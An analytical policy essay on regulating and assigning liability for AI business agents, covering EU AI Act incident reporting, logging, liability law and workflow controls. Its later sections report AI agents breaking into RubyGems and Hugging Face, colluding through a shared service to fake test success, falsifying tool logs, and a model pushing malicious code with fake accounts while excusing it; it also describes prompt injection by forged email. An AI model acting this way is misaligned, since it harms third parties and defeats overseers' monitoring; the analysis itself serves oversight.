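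A duty to report any unauthorised entry into an outsider's system, whatever the damage, would have covered both cases. It would also be easier to apply than a test of how serious the harm was, and the number of reports should be manageable because there are so few frontier developers.

For ordinary business agents, patterns of incidents matter more than single reports. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting partly as an early-warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. If the same hidden instruction led agents at 200 furniture makers to each pay a fraudulent €4,400 invoice, the total loss would be €880,000, but each company would see only its own invoice. Article 73 would not require anyone to connect the cases. The system provider is in the best position to do so, if its customers tell it about their losses.

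### Why it is hard to show that an agent caused the harm

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of such a link. The provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline and complete it later (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

If an applicant with a career break misses the furniture maker's shortlist and suspects unlawful discrimination, the provider could run her application through the agent 100 times with the break and 100 times without it. A single rerun would prove little because a model may produce different results from the same input. If she made the shortlist 20 times with the break and 70 times without it, the break almost certainly affected her chances.

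That experiment works only if the provider can restore the agent to its earlier state. The agent may have added 50 notes to its memory since the decision, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. Article 73 forbids providers from altering a system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes of an incident until they have informed the authorities. An agent with memory changes whenever it works, so the provider would need the same dated copies used to trace drift, including one from around the time of the decision.

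Several companies may also have contributed to a loss. In the forged-email case, the thief sent the message, the model followed it, the provider's product allowed edits to bank details, and the furniture maker required no confirmation. If any one of these things had not happened, the merchant would probably have received its money, so each company can truthfully say that another could have prevented the loss.

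These questions matter less for reporting than they would in court, because a regulator needs only a warning. The phrase "reasonable likelihood" lets a provider report before resolving them. Providers may still hesitate if they fear that a report will count against them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, notes that under the equivalent duty for model developers, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

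### The attack that OpenAI did not report

On 12 May 2026, the maintainers of RubyGems, a public library of software packages, stopped accepting new accounts because of what looked like a major attack involving hundreds of packages. Four months later, three independent researchers, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, concluded that OpenAI's agents were very probably responsible.

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) summarises the evidence linking the packages to OpenAI's agents. Many of the packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address, and a language model appeared to have written the code. Agents that OpenAI had confirmed were its own had earlier taken over disused wikis, and the packages fetched similar files using similar tricks. Willison finds this similarity the most convincing evidence. Many of the packages collected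 public data from UK government websites. Some also tried to steal access keys through a flaw that RubyGems fixed more than two months later, though it is unclear whether they succeeded.

OpenAI began investigating a report linking AI agents to an attack on RubyGems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*). It then said that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, but that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

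It is less clear whether OpenAI broke the law. Soares says the AI Act required the report, but Euractiv notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. If the attempts to steal keys failed, OpenAI could argue that there was no serious breach. Lawyers disagree even about a stronger case. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI did notify the AI Office. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover that attack. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that OpenAI had to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

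Willison thinks OpenAI either could not find the RubyGems attack in its own logs, even after the other incidents had given it reason to look, or knew about it and did not tell the maintainers. OpenAI may also not have searched the older logs thoroughly. A shorter reporting deadline would help only with deliberate silence, because a deadline that runs from awareness doesn't start until someone finds the incident. A rule could require developers to search past logs for similar behaviour whenever they discover an incident. OpenAI has since announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster.

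### Can regulators keep up?

Outside researchers, not the AI Office, uncovered the RubyGems attack. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that regulators lack suitable tools because their oversight is intermittent while agents act continuously. They add that governments struggle to provide the technical expertise and expensive institutions needed to oversee agents.

The furniture maker's agent makes about 100,000 payments a year. If ten went to thieves, an inspector who read 200 payments chosen at random would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. But if the log recorded account changes and confirmations in fixed fields, she could list every payment to a changed account that nobody had confirmed within minutes. A regulator with few staff therefore gains more from a standard log format than from more frequent visits. It would also need the right to run its own searches, since a company that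 selects the entries can leave out those that reflect badly on it.

Responsibility for EU supervision is also divided. The AI Office would generally supervise the furniture maker's hiring agent if the company that trained the model had also built the agent, but a national authority would normally do so if another company had built it on the same model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this split could delay intervention. A national authority might receive a complaint about hiring that was caused by a flaw in the model, while the experts who could recognise the flaw worked at the AI Office in Brussels.

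The AI Office has begun to use its powers over developers. It is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, calls requests for information a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Such requests rely on the companies' own records, which apparently were not enough to establish what had happened in the RubyGems case.

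The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can use data protection law to scrutinise agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the regulator has made enquiries to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. In some reported cases, agents had bypassed protections or used unauthorised channels. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance.

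According to the same article, after two years of scrutiny the ICO had secured changes, or promises of changes, from ten of the eleven model developers it had selected. It paused work on the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's chatbot. The regulator's staff could not give thousands of deployers the same attention.

General guidance reaches more companies. The ICO opened a call for evidence on agents on 8 October 2026 and closed it on 20 November. The call binds nobody, but it will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The call contains 30 requests for evidence (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The ICO asks how companies keep tamper-evident records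 that show an agent's identity alongside its actions, and how audit trails can show whose data the agent used. It also asks what developers should tell deployers so that each knows its legal role. Good answers could give the furniture maker a fairly specific model for its own log.

### How much should a company record?

Storage is unlikely to be the main cost. If each of the invoice agent's 2,000 daily actions produced 80 kilobytes of text, a year's log would take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The furniture maker would spend more on connecting its records to the provider's, protecting them and paying people to investigate alerts. A coding agent that runs all day would produce far more text, but people's time would probably still cost more than storage.

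A full log is also a valuable target for attackers, because it would put suppliers' prices, bank details and private emails in one place. The hiring agent's log would add CVs and interview answers. The system provider may not want customers to see its instructions to the model, and the furniture maker may not want the provider to see what it pays for oak. Data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when the need ends, which is in tension with keeping everything in case somebody complains.

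Employees also have reasons to object to detailed logs. A log that shows whether the clerk opened the evidence before she approved a payment also shows how fast she works and when she takes a break. The company could use it to find out whether she has enough time for each case, or to discipline her for being slow. In Germany, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the furniture maker might have to negotiate with its works council. It could agree to use individual records only to investigate incidents and to report ordinary workloads only for the team as a whole.

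A company can avoid some of these conflicts by keeping different records for different periods. It could keep a short entry with the action, time, agent, model version, permission and approval for years. It could keep the full emails, CVs and model inputs encrypted for a shorter time, allow access only after a complaint or at a regulator's request, and log each access. The shorter period would still be difficult to choose, because a merchant usually notices a missing payment within weeks, but an applicant who complained after a year might find that the company had kept the record of her ranking and deleted the notes that produced it.

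## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

An agent's records also help decide who pays for its mistakes. If the timber merchant demands its €4,400 or a rejected applicant goes to court, someone has to establish what the agent did and which company should bear the loss. Regulators and legislators have settled part of this by ruling out the defence that a company's agent acted on its own.

### Autonomy is not a defence

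Karen Croxson, a senior official at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), told an event in Parliament that businesses remain responsible for what their AI agents say and do, according to the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*. In March 2026, the CMA, which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses that use agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). The CMA expects people to review an agent's performance regularly, including how it handles refunds and complaints. If an agent breaks the rules, the business must promptly correct its workflow, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*.

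On 30 October the CMA and three other regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. These agents act for individuals, for example by shopping for them, so the statement is not about the furniture maker's invoice agent. In a November letter to ministers (DRCF, 2026), the regulators described what they expect of firms that launch personal agents.

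California has put a similar principle into a statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much others were at fault, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If the furniture maker were sued in California over a wrong payment, for example, it could blame a faulty update from the system provider.

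AB 316 therefore removes one argument but does not determine which company pays. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* still described liability for harm to consumers as "wide open".

### What a claimant has to prove

The answer depends on the legal route, and the merchant and the applicant have quite different options. Details vary between countries.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Unpaid timber merchant | Rejected applicant |
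|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | An agreement and a breach of it | Strong claim against the furniture maker | Usually no contract yet |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong by an employee or legal agent in the course of the work | Possible if a clerk was careless | Possible if a recruiter discriminated |
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness, causation and a loss the law recognises | Difficult against the provider or developer | Difficult |
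| EU product liability | A defect, a covered type of damage and causation | Not available | Not available |
| Discrimination law | Unlawful treatment of, or effect on, a protected group | Not relevant | Usually the best route |

The merchant doesn't need to mention AI in its contract claim. It delivered 44 boards, and paying a thief does not normally settle the furniture maker's debt. The furniture maker will probably have to pay again and then try to recover the money from someone else.

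The merchant's position is weaker if its own carelessness helped the thief. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a US car dealer paid over $700,000 to hackers who had taken over the seller's email account. A federal appeals court sent the case back for trial to examine which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud.

An agent can also create a contract that nobody wanted. Suppose the furniture maker's agent orders 400 boards instead of 40. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the company. That may depend on apparent authority, which exists when a company's words or conduct lead an outsider reasonably to believe that someone may act for it. The furniture maker might create this impression by giving the agent a purchasing address and honouring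 its earlier orders. The agent's own assurance that it may buy timber would not be enough, and an order ten times the usual size might lead a reasonable merchant to check that it was authorised.

A court may also have to decide whose knowledge counts when software trades on a mistake. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on the exchange. Singapore's highest court upheld the trades. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program. That test works for a program whose rules somebody chose in advance, but it is hard to apply to the accounts-payable agent because nobody chose its order for 400 boards.

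### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit at work, even if it was careful itself. The rule can also cover other people who act for a company. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading summary of US agency law, recognises as agents only people, organisations and other bodies that can hold rights and duties. The rule is hard to apply to AI agents because they don't have that status.

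A court could treat the accounts-payable agent as a tool, and the claimant would usually have to show that the furniture maker used it carelessly. The court could instead apply vicarious liability by analogy, which would make the furniture maker pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Baker McKenzie expects courts generally to hold the people and companies behind an agent responsible, but they could do so under either standard.

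*Mobley v. Workday* concerns a different kind of agent, the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley applied without success for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools. He alleges that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California let his main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' legal agent, because they had allegedly delegated their traditional job of rejecting applicants to it. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a system provider could be directly liable to applicants it has never dealt with.

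### Carelessness and purely financial loss

To win in negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss the law recognises. The best-known case involving a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy his ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but another page on the airline's website said otherwise. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

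A small-claims decision like this does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Moffatt was also the airline's customer and relied on information from its website, whereas the merchant would have no such relationship with the model developer. Courts in England and Germany, among others, generally don't make a careless stranger pay for a purely financial loss. Even if the developer trained the model carelessly, the merchant might have no claim against it.

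Courts will judge reasonable care partly by accepted practice. A judge could use the guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies as evidence of what a prudent company does. The guidance is voluntary, but a furniture maker that ignored it may struggle to explain why in court.

### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation without proving carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, claimants there will mostly have to rely on its old law, because a person can't normally enforce a directive directly against a private company.

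The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer, which for an AI agent would normally be the system provider, and against the maker of a defective component, which may include the model developer. A provider can also be liable for defects that arise after sale through updates or continued learning, as long as it still controls the software. This suits agents much better than a law that covers only defects present at the time of sale.

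The limits on damage matter more for office work. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the timber merchant and the applicant could not use it. An employee who lost a finger because an agent changed the settings of a workshop saw could claim under it.

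### When the evidence is missing

A claimant seldom has the agent's logs. Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

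The duty covers only evidence that the defendant still has. The AI Act's minimum period for keeping logs is six months, but an injured person normally has three years to sue. A company that routinely deleted a log may therefore avoid the presumption it would face for hiding it. Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to keep the essential log entries until the deadline for claims has passed.

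No equivalent EU rule covers negligence claims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

Applicants are better protected. Under EU discrimination law, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected applicant had no right to see the employer's file on the successful candidate, but that a refusal to give any information could help establish such facts. If the hiring agent penalised career breaks, a woman could argue that this indirectly discriminated by sex, because more women than men take them. A furniture maker that couldn't explain the ranking would struggle to rebut her claim.

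### Why incentives that work on a clerk may not work on an agent

The furniture maker can motivate a clerk with a bonus, check her work and dismiss her if she steals. Economists study these arrangements as principal-agent problems, in which one party, the principal, relies on another who knows more or wants something different. Kolt applies this theory and the law of agency to AI agents and finds four familiar problems.

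The first problem is hidden information. Before the furniture maker buys an agent, it can't easily tell whether a general office product can handle its invoices, and afterwards it may not know how well the agent did. US law requires a human agent to tell the principal about important facts that the agent knows or should know. This duty is much harder to apply to a model because researchers can't yet reliably establish what a model "knows".

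Instructions that leave an agent discretion create a different problem. Kolt describes a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without specifying what to sell, to whom or by what methods. A human agent is legally expected to interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes to ask for clarification. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to be less certain about their users' goals, which should make them ask more often.

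Human agents may also be disloyal, usually because they put their own interests first. Kolt found only limited, though growing, evidence in early 2025 that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But an AI agent may serve the company that built it at the user's expense. For instance, an accounts-payable agent might steer payments to a service that earns the agent's provider a commission. One remedy Kolt discusses is a presumption of disloyalty, which would require an explanation of how the agent's actions benefit the user.

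Delegation can weaken the principal's control further. The law of agency generally lets a human agent appoint a subagent only with the principal's consent or in an emergency. An AI agent, however, might call another company's agent to translate an invoice without anyone at the furniture maker knowing.

The usual ways of controlling human agents work less well on software. A fine doesn't deter a model that has no interest in money, and many failures come from incompetence, which a bonus wouldn't fix. Giving agents their own money to protect would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Agents work too fast for people to check everything they do, and a second AI system monitoring them may have similar weaknesses. A company can still switch an agent off, but if the agent pays 400 suppliers a day, doing so would disrupt those payments.

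*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that designers can limit the outcomes an agent can bring about and reward it for behaviour that serves the principal, although hidden information will persist because monitoring is expensive. The furniture maker can limit outcomes with a spending cap, but it has little control over the rewards because the developer chooses most of them in training.

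Kolt makes a strong argument against punishing software, but fines and damages still affect the companies behind it. A provider that has to pay for an agent's mistaken payments has a strong reason to add a confirmation step. This works only if a company that could have prevented the loss has to pay for it.

### One loss and many companies

Gardhouse and colleagues use the term "many-hands problem" for the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an agent. They argue that the AI Act relies too heavily on providers disclosing information to one another, and that agents widen the gaps in what each company knows.

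The bank also has a role. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name on a transfer matches the account holder's, but business customers can opt out of the check for batch payments.

Suppose a thief sends several forged emails and the agent makes eleven payments of €4,400 to the wrong accounts. Who should bear the €48,400 loss depends on what happened beforehand.

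- **The ignored warning.** The provider shipped the product with edits to bank details switched off. Its manual explained that the model sometimes follows hidden instructions and told customers to confirm changes by telephone. The furniture maker switched the edits on and telephoned nobody.
- **The faulty update.** The furniture maker required confirmation and tested that the software enforced it. An overnight update from the provider then made the software skip this check whenever the confirmation service was slow. The developer had also told the provider that its new model resisted hidden instructions as well as the old one did, although its own tests had shown otherwise.

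No law supplies a formula, but a judge who divided the loss according to fault might arrive at something like this.

| | Ignored warning | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Nothing | 20%, or €9,680 |
| System provider | 10%, or €4,840 | 70%, or €33,880 |
| Deployer | 90%, or €43,560 | 10%, or €4,840 |

In the first case, the provider pays a little because its product let customers switch on a dangerous feature without a confirmation step. In the second, the furniture maker pays a little because a lower daily ceiling would have reduced the loss. Any such division depends on records of the settings, the update and the developer's tests, and three different companies hold them.

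### How contracts and insurance move the loss

The furniture maker still has to pay its suppliers in both cases, and its contract with the provider may stop it from recovering much. Software companies commonly cap their liability at the fees a customer has paid over the past year. If the furniture maker pays €500 a month, the cap is €6,000. After the faulty update, it would recover €6,000 and bear the other €42,400, which is 88% of the loss instead of 10%. It has no contract with the developer, and a negligence claim against the developer would face the usual obstacle that the loss is purely financial.

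The provider may be in a similar position. A large customer can demand a higher liability cap, while a large developer can refuse to accept more than token liability. A small provider between the two could then pay for a flaw in a model it can't inspect.

The law limits such terms somewhat. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act, a cap in one business's standard terms with another has to be reasonable, and German courts review standard terms even more strictly. The EU's Product Liability Directive goes further and bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude or limit their liability to an injured person. But the directive doesn't cover the furniture maker's loss, and suing over €42,400 could cost the firm much of what it might win.

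Insurance could spread the loss, but policies are often written for mistakes made by people. Crime insurance can cover payments a company makes after a thief deceives an employee, but an insurer might refuse to pay if the thief deceived only software. Such policies also often require the policyholder to confirm any new bank details through a separate channel. The furniture maker might fail to meet that condition because of its provider's faulty update.

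Some insurers want to avoid AI risks altogether. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them general liability exclusions for harm connected with generative AI. General liability insurance wouldn't normally cover a stolen payment, but the exclusions would matter if an agent's instructions led to an injury.

Insurers could also improve controls. An insurer that makes a confirmed phone call a condition of payment in effect sets a workflow rule, which it can revise at each annual renewal. But the rule can bind only companies that buy the cover, and insurers are concerned with claims they might have to pay, not with harm to people who will never make a claim.

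### Could liability make detailed rules unnecessary?

If companies had to pay for all the harm their agents caused, legislators might not need to prescribe phone calls or spending caps. The furniture maker knows its suppliers and could choose the cheapest effective precaution. Suppose it handles 1,000 account changes a year and a phone call for each costs €6, or €6,000 in total. Without the calls, one forgery a month succeeds and costs €4,400, or €52,800 a year, so a company that bears the full loss will make the calls.

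If it expects to bear only a tenth of the loss, its share is €5,280, and the calls now cost it more than they save. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works well when companies know more than regulators about the risks they create, and badly when they can't pay for the harm or are unlikely to be sued. All three conditions can apply to agents at once.

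Insolvency is the simplest way for liability to fail. Suppose the faulty update costs 200 customers €48,400 each, or €9.68 million in total, and no liability cap applies. A start-up with €200,000 in assets can lose only about 2% of the total, so the threat of liability gives it little more reason to test the update than a €200,000 loss would. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for cars, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

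Causation can be impossible to prove even when every company is solvent. The furniture maker's agent rejects 290 of 300 applicants, and perhaps 30 of those rejected would have made the shortlist if it had treated career breaks fairly. Most will never suspect this. An applicant who did might be able to show that the ranking was discriminatory, but not that she would have got the job, since at most one of the 30 could have been hired. Her compensation might be too small to justify a lawsuit. Collective actions such as *Mobley* spread the costs over many claimants, but someone has to notice a pattern first.

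Some harms are also too large or too widely spread for compensation to work. No developer could pay for a long power grid failure, and money can't restore a life. Public authorities can go to court without waiting for each victim to prove a loss. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance (conduct that endangers the public at large). Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct.

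The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored warning signs for weeks. AB 316 would probably prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but the company can still dispute foreseeability. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That complaint may be fair, but it could also help the state, because a risk that every major laboratory has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. The court has yet to test any of these claims.

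Even if California wins, the case may take years, and a judge will be deciding after the event what a careful laboratory should have done. A detailed rule could set that standard in advance and make private claims easier. Under the EU's product liability directive, a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of damage that occurred. Legislators could extend this presumption to financial losses. If the law required payment software to block payments to changed accounts until somebody had confirmed them, the furniture maker would only need to prove that the updated software had let the payments through.

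## Can workflow controls replace rules on models?

A rule that payment software must block unconfirmed accounts applies no matter which model the agent runs on. If legislators could write every important rule this way, they might not need to regulate the models behind business agents.

### The case for replacement

The harm an AI agent can cause depends on what it can reach and where it works. If an agent with access to a furniture maker's bank account misreads a document, it may send €4,400 owed to a timber merchant to the wrong place. The same mistake made while helping a student would produce a poor summary. The furniture maker knows what its agent can reach and where it works, but the model's developer does not.

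The furniture maker can also act on that knowledge. Kaptein and colleagues call removing a permission genuine enforcement, because it holds however badly the model behaves. The removal is also easier for an inspector to check than a model's tendencies are.

Controls also outlast models. A test result describes one version of a model, and developers release new versions every few months. A payment cap that the furniture maker sets in January still applies if it is using a newer model in June. Brokers' order limits likewise apply to trading algorithms written after the limits became law.

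Rules on models can burden harmless uses as well. Suppose a law made developers train every model to ask a person before doing anything hard to undo. That would suit payments, but a hotel's agent would also have to ask before sending each of its 1,000 daily booking confirmations, because nobody can unsend an email. A rule that covered only payments would not affect those emails.

Even specialists in model behaviour put containment first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. If an accounts department could meet that standard, the quality of its model would affect how much work got done but not how much damage the agent could do.

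### The case against

A control on a payment script only has to guard against accidents, because a script never looks for another way to pay. An agent that is blocked may try another way, and the flexibility that makes it useful for unusual invoices may also lead it to bypass the control.

The furniture maker also doesn't know how often its model looks for a way around a block, and it may not employ anyone who could find and close the other routes. The developer can run thousands of trials to measure how often the model does this.

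Better models do not necessarily make old controls safer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far and also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a more capable model may misbehave less often but do more damage when it does. A payment cap would still work with a new model, but a barrier that held only because the old model couldn't find a way past it might not.

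Finally, a flaw in a model reaches every company that uses it, and although each company can protect itself, none can repair the model.

### Seven ways for the invoice agent to fail

The table tests both arguments on the invoice agent. A layer can prevent a failure if it can stop that failure even when the other layers don't work. A layer that can only limit a failure makes it rarer or less damaging.

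| Failure | Can prevent it | Can only limit it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error: the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order | Workflow, if the company's records reveal the error | Model | Software can compare the invoice, order and delivery note every time; training makes mistakes rarer but doesn't end them |
| Prompt injection: a forged email changes the merchant's bank account | Workflow | Model | Payment software can reject an unconfirmed account even if the email fools the model; a thief can keep trying until the model fails |
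| Excessive access: the agent can edit records it only needs to read | Product and workflow | Model | The provider or the furniture maker can remove the permission; a careful model may leave it unused until somebody tricks it |
| Forbidden means: software blocks an overdue invoice, and the agent pays it through the refund tool | Neither on its own | Model and workflow | Training makes attempts rarer; controls stop only the routes that somebody has thought to close |
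| Misuse by an insider: a clerk invents a supplier and tells the agent to pay it | Workflow | Model | A second person can check new suppliers; the model may see nothing odd in the request |
| Several agents interacting: one agent creates an order to match an invoice, and another pays because an order exists | Workflow, if one control covers both agents | Model | Each agent follows its own instructions, so the fault shows only when somebody looks at both |
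| The same fault in many firms: an update makes the model worse at spotting forgeries everywhere | Model, if the developer's tests detect the fault | Workflow | The developer can hold back the update; each company can cap only its own loss |

Workflow controls can prevent five of the seven failures, which is roughly what someone who wants them to replace rules on models would predict for an agent with few tools. A better model would help with those five, but it could not replace the controls.

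The failure with two agents is easy to prevent once somebody has noticed it. The furniture maker could have its software ignore any order created after the invoice arrived. The failure is harder to notice, because each agent's log looks correct. Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar case at a bank that has to keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and delegates a task to a trading agent, whose reply contains related information that the advisory agent should not hold alongside the deal data. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own, so the bank could detect the breach only with a control that followed both.

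The two remaining failures are a harder problem for those who want to replace rules on models with workflow controls. Two incidents from July 2026 provide evidence of what happens when models pursue their goals by forbidden means.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a scientist from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

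OpenAI had assigned tens of thousands of agents to separate security exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises had no solution by the permitted method. Agents given these exercises began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages through an internal service they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

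The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the exercises, so that they could make a faked success look real. They had already worked out the answers but believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so they could have passed by submitting those answers. They joined the attack even though they knew it was out of bounds and unethical.

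OpenAI had received a warning a few days earlier, on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the same internal service. OpenAI opened a security investigation, paused several tests, worked on the flaw that had given agents too much access, and replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted the exercises on 7 July, and within a day agents were leaving messages for each other again. OpenAI had dealt with one weakness, but the agents still tended to look for others.

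Some agents also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified tool results, although all the cases they noticed were small trials. A log stored out of the agent's reach can therefore still be false if the agent can alter the software that writes it. The furniture maker would probably have to rely on its provider's assurance that its agent can't alter that software.

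The break-in is weaker evidence against well-built controls. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents but let them share a service in which they could write messages. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring." He said that this and similar incidents at other organisations arose from different failures, but that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them.

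To get through the transcripts in six days, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in the agents' work and expect that they missed others.

### The Mythos 5 test

The same month, the UK's AISI had an incident with agents it had deliberately given internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

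In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. A member of the public became suspicious and examined the code in a safe environment, and the maintainer refused it. When a reviewer pointed out the problem, the model called it an "honest mistake", appeared to correct it and then tried to add malicious code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people's vigilance.

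The agents were trying to complete the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible without breaking the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs they could have completed within the rules. AISI had not specifically told them to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then tested whether clearer information would have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), they replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the summary that the model used to track its work. They added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued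 in three of 25 runs. A normal user would put such an order in the standing instructions, where it might have more effect.

Mythos 5 often said the attack would harm a real person when the researchers asked it directly, but it attacked when they let it resume the task. Five other models showed a smaller gap between their answers and their actions. A buyer therefore can't learn how an agent will behave by asking it.

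Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often cited a file showing that he used an AI coding assistant, but many real programmers use one. Anthropic found similar reasoning in an incident of its own. A monitor that read the model's records would probably not have raised an alarm in that case, because the reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

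### Same scenarios, different models

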